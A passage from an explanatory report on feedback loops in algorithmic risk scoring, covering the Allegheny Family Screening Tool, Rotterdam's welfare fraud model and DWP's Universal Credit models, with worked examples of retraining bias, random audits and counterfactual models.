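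These data show that the sample was badly skewed, but not how much of the skew the model caused. Tip-offs and theme investigations could have produced it without any algorithm. The city withheld the labels and did not reveal which people it had selected at random, so Braun and colleagues could not measure the feedback loop or check whether the model was more accurate for some groups than others.

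The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") that the model's use of low literacy, which can stand in for other characteristics, could bias its results, and that the city had not done enough to prevent this. Gemeente.nu's *gemeenten worstelen met ethische risicos ai deel 2*, a later account of that report, added that the city had trained the model only on people it had re-examined and should have used data on all recipients. Using that data would not be enough on its own, because nobody knows whether recipients the city never checked have broken the rules. Counting them all as honest would repeat the error of treating uninvestigated families as safe.

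Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) proposes training a new model only on people selected at random. It also states that the city does not tell the officials who carry out the checks why it selected a person. Withholding the reason keeps a high score from influencing an official's conclusions, but it does not change who gets checked.

### Loops that need no model

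Many of these loops are older than risk scores. Saxena and colleagues note that hotline workers consider a family's earlier referrals when deciding whether to investigate a new one. If a screener investigates a fourth referral because of the first three, the investigation adds to the family's file and makes a fifth referral more likely to lead to a visit. Criminal courts do something similar without an algorithm. Laufer mentions "three-strikes" rules, which recommend much harsher sentences for repeat offenders.

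A model can strengthen such a loop by applying it to every family. Before the AFST, some Allegheny screeners often skipped the search of the county's records, so an old treatment record might never influence the decision, but the software checks the records every time. Screeners also weigh the same event differently, so some of their mistakes may cancel out, while a model repeats its mistake for every family with that record.

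A score also makes it harder to see where the risk estimate came from. The case file may show that an earlier investigation resulted from a malicious call, but someone who sees only a score of 16 can't tell whether it reflects serious harm or several investigations that found none. When modellers train a new model on past decisions, a habit of one group of screeners can influence decisions long after those screeners have left.

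A model may also weaken a feedback loop that existed before it. A screener who sees a long file may assume the family is high-risk, while fitting a model to thousands of families may show that referrals closed with no findings predict very little. Past involvement also reflects more than the agency's own attention, since scores that rely heavily on it also tracked hospital visits in Allegheny and Colorado.

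### When staff ignore the score

In Pagan and colleagues' classification, every feedback loop starts from the decision, and a human decision-maker can use information the model lacks. How much a model affects its own future data therefore depends on how often it changes what staff do.

In Rotterdam, the scores directly shaped the later data because the city invited the people with the highest scores. In Allegheny, decisions moved only part of the way towards the score after the AFST launched, so the tool probably influenced at most a modest part of the later data. In Douglas County's recorded meetings, the score changed only two decisions, so a new model trained on those referrals would be almost unaffected by the old one.

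If staff rarely followed the risk score, its errors would have less effect on the new data, but the data would still reflect staff's own decisions and errors. Families whom the teams screened out would have no investigation findings, investigations would count as past involvement, and services would change what later happened to families. A family's next score could still rise because of an investigation that the earlier score did not cause.

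Some disagreement with the score can improve the data. If staff investigated only high-scoring families, the agency would learn very little about danger in the others. Allegheny investigated some families whose displayed scores were too low, and a later model could learn from those cases. But screeners had picked out these families as worrying, so the results would probably exaggerate the risk among low-scoring families in general.

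## What retraining does to errors

Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data. Agencies retrain because families, laws and databases change, and a model fitted to old records gradually stops matching them. If staff used the old model to make the decisions recorded in the new data, retraining can preserve, enlarge or remove the old model's errors. The result depends largely on how the agency uses the score to decide whom to investigate or serve next.

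### A false gap between two groups

Suppose a county has two groups of 1,000 families each, and 10% of the families in each group have a child in danger. One year, for reasons unrelated to danger, it investigates 300 families from group A and 100 from group B, and finds a child in danger in 30 families from A and 10 from B. A modeller divides these counts by all 1,000 families in each group and gets rates of 3% and 1%, which the county uses to allocate its next 400 investigations.

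| How the county allocates them | Investigated (A / B) | Children found (A / B) | New rates (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the old rates | 300 / 100 | 30 / 10 | 3% / 1% |
| All to the higher-rated group | 400 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 4% / 0% |
| Equally | 200 / 200 | 20 / 20 | 2% / 2% |

Proportional allocation reproduces the false gap every year, no matter how often the county retrains the model. If all the investigations go to group A, group B no longer appears in the new data, although 100 of its families still have a child in danger. Equal allocation removes the gap in one round but leaves the rates far too low.

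The error again comes from counting uninvestigated families as safe. Leaving them out would give the correct 10% for both groups, unless the county had stopped investigating group B altogether.

### The urn model of policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved what happens when this kind of allocation continues indefinitely. Its model describes police patrols, not child protection.

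One officer visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds a red ball for every incident on file in area A and a black ball for every incident in area B. Each day goes as follows:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back. The officer goes to the area of that colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λA in area A or λB in area B.
3. If the officer discovers one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

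The basic model assumes that the prediction uses only these counts, that officers discover crime at its true rate, and that crime is recorded only when an officer is there to find it. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the correct split of patrols is 50/50, but the patrols do not converge to it. Their long-run split is random, and the starting counts determine which splits are likely. In an urn model that starts with 30 red and 10 black balls, matching the county's 30 and 10 cases, area A receives 75% of patrols on average, and its share usually ends up between about 60% and 90%.

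If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where the proof shows that the officer ends up going only to the second area. But the proof is a poor guide to how quickly such a small difference would matter. A rough calculation from the model, with large and equal starting counts, shows that the second area's count would have to grow to about 31 billion times its starting size before that area received 90% of patrols. With rates of 10% and 20%, it would have to grow to only 81 times its starting size.

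The simulations moved faster because they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round, which imitates a model trained only on recent data. They used drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most incidents on file started with 609 and 379 balls, and the researchers estimated that they had 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 57% of officers to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of officers sent there moved towards 100%.

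Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop because they are recorded no matter where officers patrol. If residents report crime accurately and their reports count for half the weight, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. The correct share is 57%, so the error is small and the loop does not run away.

The proposed correction discards some of the discovered incidents. After a discovery, someone draws a second ball, and the new incident goes into the urn only if the second ball has the other colour. If area A gets 90% of the visits, the file loses 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in area B. With p as the share of red balls, the chances of adding a ball are

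red: p × λA × (1 − p)

black: (1 − p) × λB × p

Both contain p(1 − p), so new balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB, the ratio of the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also tested a version of the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run. The corrected ones stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy.

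A runaway loop is less likely in child protection because agencies mostly hear about families from callers, who resemble the residents reporting crime in the model. But callers report some kinds of families more readily than others, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if recorded incidents do not reflect the true rates.

### When help makes a risk disappear

Retraining can also make a real risk seem to disappear. Suppose a certain kind of family has a 20% risk of harm, help lowers it to 10%, and a county offers help whenever the estimated risk is at least 15%. The county retrains its model after each round.

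| Round | Training data come from | Estimated risk | Does the county help? | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Families without help | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | Families with help | 10% | No | 20% |
| 3 | Families without help | 20% | Yes | 10% |
| 4 | Families with help | 10% | No | 20% |

Although each model fits its training data perfectly, its estimates are wrong by a factor of two once the county acts on them. Among 1,000 such families, each round without help results in 100 more cases of harm.

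Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) studied this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They use "naive updating" to mean replacing a score without allowing for what people did in response to the old one. They showed that successive scores can then swing between two values indefinitely, as in the table, or settle at a point where they predict their own effect. They also showed that better model-fitting can make the results worse. In the table, for example, a more precise model in round 2 would only estimate the misleading 10% more precisely.

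A score can settle if help increases gradually with the estimate. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the estimate brings enough help to lower the actual risk by half a point:

actual risk = 20% − ½ × estimated risk

The first estimate is 20%, and the next four are 10%, 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, getting closer to 13.3%. An estimate of 13.3% is accurate, but only because people keep responding to it.

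Some of the same researchers faced this problem in practice in Scotland when they worked on SPARRA, a score that estimates a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. They built version 4 from records for 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see scores from version 3. If a doctor responded to a high score by changing a frail patient's medicines, and the patient stayed out of hospital, the records would make similar patients seem at lower risk than they would be without that care. The mathematical results show that this can bias a new score, but they do not measure how much it biased SPARRA.

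### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights in the AFST, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once people use that model. Fybish and Susnjak explain that the usual theory of machine learning assumes a fixed distribution, whereas here it changes with the model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

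PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one record and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that record. An agency that retrains does not minimise this quantity, because it has data only from the model it has been using. Instead it carries out repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

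ε < γ/β

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **ε (sensitivity)** is how far the data can move for a given change in the model.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change a little.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the data leave little doubt about the best parameters.

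Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example of gradual help, with ½ × (outcome − estimate)² as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is ½. The distance therefore halves each round, from 6.7 percentage points to 3.3 and then 1.7. If each extra point in the estimate lowered the risk by a full point, ε would be 1 and the estimates would alternate between 20% and 0% forever.

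The county with a 15% cut-off fails the condition. A tiny change in an estimate near the cut-off starts or stops help for a whole group of families, so no finite ε bounds the response. Defaults attached to a score, like Allegheny's, can create a similar jump, but staff overrides make it smaller.

The theorem requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, so it does not directly cover Rotterdam's 500 decision trees or the AFST's lasso, whose penalty has a sharp corner at zero. But the idea behind ε, that a model's scores can change the data it is later trained on, still applies. This effect was probably small in Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues found that scores rarely changed decisions.

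### Stable models that are still bad

In the county that allocates investigations in proportion to rates of 3% and 1%, retraining the model produces the same two rates every year, even though both rates and the gap between them are wrong.

In the gradual-help example, the stable estimate of 13.3% is accurate. But if the county had kept providing the help prompted by the first estimate of 20%, the actual risk would have stayed at 10%, which means 33 fewer cases of harm per 1,000 families.

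A stable model can also cause the event it predicts. Suppose that 5% of a certain kind of family would lose a child to foster care if nobody had a score, and that higher scores lead to more removals:

removal rate = 5% + ½ × estimated risk

With retraining, the model's prediction settles at 10%. A modeller who tests it on new data will find it perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the families have a child removed, but half of those removals happen only because of the score.

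Minimising the performative risk directly would not solve this either. With the same squared loss, the best estimate in the example of gradual help is 22.5%, which brings enough help to lower the actual risk to 8.75%. Exaggerating the danger reduces the loss because rarer harm is easier to predict. In the removal example, the best estimate is 0%, although 5% of families still lose a child. Fybish and Susnjak describe a tension between making accurate predictions and steering people towards a good outcome. An agency that wants accurate estimates and safe children has to pursue the two aims separately.

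### What Allegheny trained its models on

Version 1 of the AFST was in use for more than two years before version 2 replaced it. The developers could have trained version 2 on decisions that version 1 had influenced, but they used earlier data. Vaithianathan and colleagues used referrals from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children until 31 July 2016, just before version 1 launched. Version 1 still influenced version 2, because the developers changed the target and the predictors partly in response to how screeners had reacted.

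Using old records kept the feedback loop out of the training data, but the newest referral in them was more than four years old when version 2 went live. Some data definitions had since changed, so the developers had to drop public benefit records and most of the mental health predictors. State law also requires old reports to be deleted. According to Allegheny County DHS, unfounded reports disappear from the county's case-management system after a year and 120 days, and some confirmed ones after five years and 120 days. An agency therefore cannot rely indefinitely on records from before its first model.

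It is unclear whether Allegheny has since trained a model on data from after August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes a version 3 that was in use from July 2019 but does not give the years of its training data. (This version may be what the ACLU's auditors call an update of version 2.) The April 2024 research review by Allegheny County DHS gives the training-data years for the first model, 2010 to 2014, but not for later ones. The latest methodology report mentioned on the county's AFST web page dates from May 2019.

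### The half of the loop that researchers have observed

There is good evidence that the AFST changed which families the county investigated. It is much less clear how that affected the outcomes a later model would be trained on.

Allegheny County DHS published these figures for discretionary referrals under version 1, from December 2016 to November 2018.

| | No score | Low score | Medium score | High score | "Mandatory" score |
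|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of referrals investigated | 23% | 31% | 42% | 47% | 61% |
| Share of those investigations that led to services | 29% | 35% | 37% | 41% | 45% |

Staff still investigated almost a third of the low-scoring referrals, so every score category stayed in the data, unlike group B in the example. These investigations led to services nearly as often as investigations of other families, perhaps because screeners picked the most worrying of the low-scoring families.

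If screeners use low scores to skip less serious referrals but still investigate the worst ones, retraining on the investigated cases could make low-scoring families look too dangerous. Suppose that 4 of every 100 low-scoring referrals would end in a removal if the county investigated them all. Before the launch, screeners investigate 40 of them, including all 4, so the removal rate among investigated families is 10%. After the launch, they see the low scores and investigate only 20, still including all 4. The rate rises to 20%, and a model retrained on these cases would raise its estimate of the risk, although the families haven't changed. Meanwhile, investigating high-scoring families by default, even when the allegations are minor, could lower the removal rate among investigated high scorers. The new scores would then be closer together than the old ones, whereas a runaway loop would push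 them further apart. Nobody has tested this prediction in Allegheny.

The two main studies of Allegheny's outcomes are hard to reconcile. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that after Allegheny launched its screening tool, investigated referrals became 8.8 percentage points more likely to lead to a case for services and 3.0 points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. They call these overall increases, but the figures describe only referrals involving white children, because the regression has a separate term for changes among Black children. Adding that term gives a 3.6-point rise in cases for referrals involving Black children and almost no change in removals. A model retrained on these records might therefore learn a smaller racial gap in removals than the previous model did.

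By contrast, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) reports that investigations became 8 points less likely to lead to a case for services and that removals within six months also fell. It compares January 2015 to July 2016 with October 2019 to March 2021, a period that includes the first year of the pandemic. The results on removals may not conflict, because the appendix suggests that the evaluators counted removals after a new referral, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues counted any removal soon after the original referral.

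The fall in cases for services probably had little to do with the score. Cases fell by 20% among discretionary referrals and by 18% among referrals that the law required the county to investigate, where the score played no part. A model retrained on these years would learn from the county's other policy changes as well as from the effects of the earlier model. Fybish and Susnjak call outside changes "exogenous" and those that a model causes "endogenous", but a database does not record which changes are which.

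Allegheny's rule that investigators must not see the score also limits the feedback loop. The score can affect who gets investigated, but it cannot directly affect what an investigator finds or whether the county asks a judge to remove a child. In 2019, when the county considered showing the score to investigation supervisors, it named "reinforcing our own system behavior" as a risk. Los Angeles already shows a flag to the supervisors of open investigations, so retraining there could use findings and removals that the old model had influenced more directly.

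None of the studies of Allegheny, the Colorado counties, Los Angeles or Northampton traces an error from one model, through staff decisions, into the next model. Rotterdam's yearly retraining comes closest to a complete feedback loop, but the city withheld the investigation results that would show whether the model's errors grew, shrank or stayed the same.

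## Ways to measure and limit feedback

An agency can't trace an error from one model into the next using ordinary case records alone, because they contain little about families the agency never visited and often omit the score staff saw. The agency has to collect this information deliberately, and some ways of doing so are much easier to justify than others.

### Checking some cases at random

The most direct method is to check a known share of cases regardless of their score. Suppose a benefit office pays 10,000 claims and its model flags 1,000 of them. Staff check all the flagged claims, plus a randomly chosen one in 50 of the other 9,000.

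| | Flagged claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 180 |
| Chance of a check | 1 | 1/50 |
| Errors found | 300 | 9 |
| Weight | 1 | 50 |
| Estimated errors | 300 | 450 |

Each claim in the random sample had a 1-in-50 chance of selection, so it stands for 50 claims. The general rule is

estimated errors = sum of (result of each check ÷ chance of that check)

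where the result is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The office estimates 750 errors, or 7.5% of all claims. Without the weights, it would get 26% (309 errors in 1,180 checks). If it counted unchecked claims as correct, it would get 3.1%. It also learns that the model misses about 60% of the errors, which it could never find out by checking only flagged claims.

The office can use the same weights when it retrains the model, so that people with low scores count in proportion to their real numbers. However, the estimate is noisy because the sample contains only nine errors. One more would add 50 to the estimate, and the true number of errors among unflagged claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 850. The office also uses 171 checks on people whose claims are correct.

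Under this method, staff can still choose some cases themselves, and the agency then draws lots among all the cases they did not choose. But if staff can skip a case that the lottery picks, nobody knows the real chance of selection and the weights are wrong.

In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe the trade-off between "exploitation" (using what an agency already knows) and "exploration" (gathering new information). A tax office can miss a new tax shelter if it explores too little, and it wastes audits if it explores too much. They suggest that an agency could vary the share of cases it selects at random over time, but they present this as a research problem and warn against copying methods from online advertising.

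### Random checks in British benefits

Every year, a specially trained team at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews a random sample of benefit claims to estimate fraud and error. The latest sample had 13,043 claims, or 0.05% of the total, including 3,998 for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, according to the DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts the resulting estimate of Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending in 2025–26, down from 9.7% a year earlier.

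Such a small share is enough because precision depends almost entirely on the number of claims checked. If a quarter of 3,998 randomly chosen claims were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. For a group with only 100 claims in the sample, it would be about 8.5 points, so the yearly sample cannot show whether a model treats a small group fairly.

A random sample can still contain wrong labels. If a claimant does not send the evidence DWP asks for and the claim ends, the reviewers assume fraud. DWP now removes that assumption if the person claims again and the evidence is valid. This change cut the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million.

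The Department for Work and Pensions also builds random checks into a model it uses. The Universal Credit Advances model scores requests for an advance, a repayable sum that new claimants can get before their first regular payment. An employee reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment, explains that the employee also gets a random sample of low-risk requests. The employee sees no score and does not know whether the model selected the request. The model is therefore less likely to influence the employee's judgement, and the random sample shows some of the fraud the model missed.

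In 2024–25, employees found fraud 2.9 times as often in high-risk requests as in a comparison sample. DWP formed this sample by combining random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP must have either sampled the same fraction of each group or weighted the results, because the ratio could hardly exceed 2 if half the comparison sample were high-risk.

The assessment also omits the two rates behind the ratio. Fraud rates of 3% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 20%, but at the lower rates nearly all the flagged claimants would be honest. The harm to each is probably small, since the median delay for a flagged request that an employee approved was one day.

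"Fraud" here means that the employee refused to pay, so a model trained on these results would partly learn employees' habits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, states that the model learns from past outcomes of advance requests but withholds details of the training data. The random sample can correct the next model only if DWP includes it in the training data with the right weights.

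The sample could also help to settle whether the model refers some groups too often. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were only 0.58 times as likely to lead to a refusal. It flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but the refusal rates after a flag were almost the same. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes both older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred. The evidence for this is fairly strong for older claimants but weaker for non-UK nationals, because of the similar refusal rates. An estimate of missed fraud in each group would help, but the fairness assessment does not include one.

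Random and targeted checks must also use the same definition of an error. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme found errors in 20% of the Universal Credit claims it reviewed in 2024–25, while the yearly random sample found them in 24%. The lower rate may not mean that targeting did worse than chance, because the programme looks for large errors and the random sample counts anything above 10p. DWP told the auditors that this difference made the two rates hard to compare.

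The same problem will arise if DWP extends its use of models. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that DWP is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, while staff make every decision. Mixing randomly chosen claims into the same reviewers' workload would let DWP compare them fairly with the model's picks.

### Why random home visits are harder to defend

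Random checks are more intrusive in child protection than in benefits, where a check may mean sending in some payslips. In a random child protection investigation, an official questions a child whose family the agency had decided to leave alone. In Allegheny, investigating a random one in 50 of the discretionary referrals that staff closed would have added roughly 120 investigations in 2017. If 5% of them led to a removal, the rate among screened-out children in earlier years, the county would have had about six new removals to learn from and would have struggled to justify the visits to the other 114 or so families.

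An agency cannot randomly leave alarming referrals uninvestigated, and the law would forbid doing so for many of them. It would be more defensible to randomize only borderline referrals, where experienced staff disagree about what to do. An agency could also offer voluntary help at random. The county that Grimon and Mills studied already sends a family visitor to some households it has screened out. Random offers would provide some information about closed cases, but families with the most to hide might be the most likely to refuse.

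### Outcomes the agency does not record

An agency can learn about closed cases without visiting anyone by matching its scores with another institution's records. Closed cases matter because, by Grimon and Mills's calculation, most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Researchers checked the Allegheny and Colorado scores against hospital records. Colorado's statewide records are better for this than those of Pittsburgh's children's hospital, because they still include families who use a different hospital.

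Hospital records have their own biases. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 children are injured in each of two groups, but parents take 80% of injured children to hospital in the first group and 50% in the second. The records would show 8 injuries per 1,000 children in the first group and 5 in the second, so the first group's injury rate would look 60% higher. Comparing high and low scores within each group avoids some of this error, but not if families with high scores use hospitals differently from others in their group. The Allegheny team's cancer check tested for this kind of error.

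A hospital diagnosis of abuse depends on a doctor's suspicion, which may vary with a family's race or income. A count of all injuries treated in hospital depends less on suspicion but includes ordinary accidents. Both measures miss most neglect, because a hungry or unsupervised child may never need hospital care.

Hospitals are also not fully independent of child protection. Doctors must report suspected maltreatment, so an injury can lead to a referral as well as follow one. Researchers therefore have to count only visits made after the referral.

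Even perfect hospital records would reflect the agency's effect on outcomes, because a high score looks wrong if an investigation prevents the injury.

### Predicting the outcome of a stated decision

A counterfactual risk model tries to solve this problem by predicting what would happen under one particular decision, such as closing the referral. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, tested the idea on data from a child welfare hotline. Let X be everything on record about a referral, T the decision (1 for an investigation, 0 for none) and Y whether somebody refers the child again within six months. An ordinary model estimates

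E[Y | X]

which mixes families who had an investigation with families who did not. The counterfactual model estimates

E[Y⁰ | X]

where Y⁰ is what would happen without an investigation. The modeller fits it only to families whose referrals staff closed. In the earlier example of a 20% risk that help reduces to 10%, such a model would keep predicting 20%, because it learns only from families who got no help.

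The method works only if some families of every kind are not investigated. If a county investigates every family above a cut-off score, there are no comparable families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, but these are often the most serious ones.

It also assumes that X includes every cause that affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 families have identical records, but in 20 of the calls the screener hears that a child has fresh bruises. Without an investigation, 50% of those 20 families and 5% of the other 80 would be referred again, or 14% overall. If the screener investigates the 20 and closes the rest, a model fitted to the closed cases estimates 5% for all 100 families. No one could detect the mistake from the data. Coston and colleagues call the assumption untestable but possibly reasonable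 for this hotline, because the records cover most of what screeners use. The assumption is much less safe where the model does not use the details of the call.

Testing a counterfactual model is also difficult, since nobody observes Y⁰ for the families who had an investigation. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate, which in its basic form is the average over all families of

m(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − e(X)) × (Y − m(X))

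Here m(X) is the predicted risk without an investigation, and e(X) is the estimated chance of an investigation. For an investigated family, the second term is zero, so the estimate is just m(X). For a closed case, the second term corrects the prediction by its error, weighted by one over the chance of closure. The average is right if either m or e is right. The weighting is the same as for the 1-in-50 sample, but a modeller has to estimate the chance because no lottery sets it.

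The two kinds of model can perform very differently. When the decision was whether to provide services, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.40, worse than random ranking, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.63. But this comparison relies on the untestable assumption. Coston and colleagues also found that adjusting a model to equalize its ordinary error rates across groups can make its counterfactual error rates less equal.

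The AFST already does part of this, because its removal model predicts what would follow an investigation. But its developers tested version 2 mainly on investigated children, and the results can mislead if the closed cases differed from the investigated ones.

### Hiding the score and freezing the model

A county could run a small permanent version of the Colorado trial by hiding the score for, say, one family in ten. This would show whether the score still changes decisions years after launch. The county could also fit the same model separately to families with and without a visible score. Any difference between the two fits beyond chance would directly measure how far the score had altered the data.

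The Colorado trial hid the score for nearly half of its 4,681 children and could only just detect an effect on harm. A county that hid the score for a tenth of children would need about 13,000 children for the same precision, which would take nearly four years at the trial's rate of referrals. It would be able to detect changes in staff decisions sooner.

The lottery has to assign whole families and keep them in the same group, or repeat referrals will make the groups harder to compare, as they did in Douglas County. Staff who see scores every day may learn to guess the hidden ones. If showing scores helps staff protect children, families in the hidden group lose that protection, so the county needs a rule for when to end the lottery.

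Freezing the model for a fixed period is a cheaper option. If the weights stay the same for two years, a new version cannot be the cause of any change in decisions or outcomes. The county can run a candidate replacement in the background, with its scores hidden, and compare the two models before switching. Freezing does not stop an investigation from raising a family's next score. The county should still fix faults like Allegheny's zeros without delay.

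DWP's transparency record lists a different rule for the advances model, which is to retrain it after a significant fall in performance or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. Retraining can be a mistake if performance fell because the model deterred fraud. If fraudsters stop making the kind of request the model catches, its hit rate drops, and a new model trained on the latest data may no longer detect such requests. The random sample would help DWP tell whether performance fell for this reason or because the model is out of date.

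### What to log

All of these methods depend on records made at the time of the decision.

| What to record | What the agency cannot work out later without it |
|---|---|
| The score on the screen, and whether anyone opened it | What staff actually knew. A recalculated score may differ, as it did for most referrals during Allegheny's software fault |
| The model version and the input data | Which version made an error, and why. Pennsylvania law deletes some old reports, so the county may be unable to rebuild the inputs |
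| When staff saw the score and when they decided | Whether the score came first. Unreliable timestamps ruined the planned comparison of mornings and afternoons in the western county |
| The decision and the reason for any override | Whether staff had new information or just disbelieved the score |
| The chance of a random check, or whether a lottery hid the score | The right weights, and which cases can serve as a comparison |

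Storing logs costs little, but writing good reasons for overrides takes staff time. Screeners who expect a manager to use the log against them will write whatever is safest, so the people who study overrides should not also appraise staff. Logs also hold sensitive facts about families, some of which an agency may have to delete. It could still keep the score, the model version and the decision without names.

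Outsiders also need some of this information. DWP withholds the version of the advances model from its transparency record, and *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports 17 redacted fields. DWP says the details could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide the predictors, but a version number would reveal very little and would let auditors link each result to the version that produced it.

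### What agencies have adopted

DWP regularly uses random checks in benefit administration, and Rotterdam did so while its model was running. None of the published accounts of Allegheny, Los Angeles, Northampton or the Colorado counties describes random investigations of closed referrals. Northampton and the two Colorado counties hid scores at random, but only during a trial.

Researchers have compared scores with hospital records in Allegheny and Colorado, but in separate studies rather than as part of routine monitoring. Allegheny requires a written reason when a supervisor overrides the high-risk default. Los Angeles planned to collect reasons for three months in its review of low-scoring referrals.

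Doubly robust testing of counterfactual models has so far been used only in research, on historical data from a hotline. The adaptive sampling that Henderson and colleagues discuss is still a proposal, and Ensign and colleagues tested their correction for runaway feedback in predictive policing only in simulations.

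## Why agencies kept, changed or abandoned their tools

Few agencies have collected evidence that could show whether their tool helps children, so most have kept or dropped it for other reasons. The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, studied 61 cancelled or suspended government systems for *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022). The most common reasons for ending a system included the agency's doubts about whether it worked, public criticism and legal challenges.

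| Tool | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AURA, Los Angeles | Find children at risk of severe harm | Tested on old cases and never adopted |
| New Zealand's newborn study | Test a model that scored children at birth | Stopped by a minister in 2015 |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Find reported children at risk of death or serious injury | Ended in December 2017 |
| Gladsaxe, Denmark | Find vulnerable children before anyone reported them | Never put into use |
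| California's state tool | Pick out the highest-risk hotline calls | Shelved after a pilot that began in 2016 |
| Oregon's hotline tool | Help decide which referrals to investigate | Used from 2018 to June 2022 |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Pick welfare applications to investigate | Dropped after a pilot in 2023 |
| AFST, Allegheny County | Help decide which referrals to investigate | In use since 2016, with changes |
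| New York City's model | Pick open investigations for extra review | In use since 2018 |

### Too many alarms in Illinois and Los Angeles

In December 2017 the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services announced that it was ending Rapid Safety Feedback, a $366,000 programme (Associated Press, 2017). George Sheldon, who became the department's director in 2015 after a series of child deaths, had made the programme central to his reforms, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. His successor, Beverly Walker, said the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much".

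Two Florida firms, the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology, scored each child named in an abuse allegation from 1 to 100. According to Tribune figures repeated in Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software*, the software gave 4,100 children a 90% chance of death or serious injury and 369 children a 100% chance. It did not flag two children under the age of two who died after several allegations.

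Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story* explains that the score measured how closely a case resembled past cases of death or severe maltreatment. If the 90% had been a probability, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. Eckerd admitted that the wording on the state's portal had been confusing, but it defended the model, blamed errors in the data Illinois had supplied, and disputed the Tribune's use of the 4,100 figure. It also recommended giving the scores to experienced reviewers instead of front-line caseworkers.

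The two missed deaths are weak evidence against the model. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 reported children will die or nearly die, and that a model flags 500 children, including 6 of the 10. The model finds 12 times as many of these children as random flagging would, but 494 of its 500 alarms are false and it misses four children. A director will hear about those four from reporters, while nobody can identify a child the model saved. Illinois may have had a bad model, bad data or a fairly good model with a misleading label, and we can't tell which from the published figures. Walker's plans suggest that the data were part of the problem, because the department wanted to change how it linked investigations and was considering asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations.

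Los Angeles County had already tested a tool with a similar weakness, the Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment (AURA), on old cases. The software company SAS built the model. A 2017 review by the county's Office of Child Protection counted 171 correct warnings and 3,829 false ones, so about 96% of the warnings were wrong. The county did not adopt AURA. Its current tool, which flags open investigations for closer supervision, also raises many false alarms, but these mostly take up a supervisor's time.

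### Oregon and California worry about race

Oregon's child welfare agency started using its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. The tool resembled the AFST, but its developers added a statistical correction meant to make its errors more equal across racial groups. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported that the agency would stop using the tool at the end of the month and switch to the manual Structured Decision Making system. Officials said they expected the change to reduce racial disparities.

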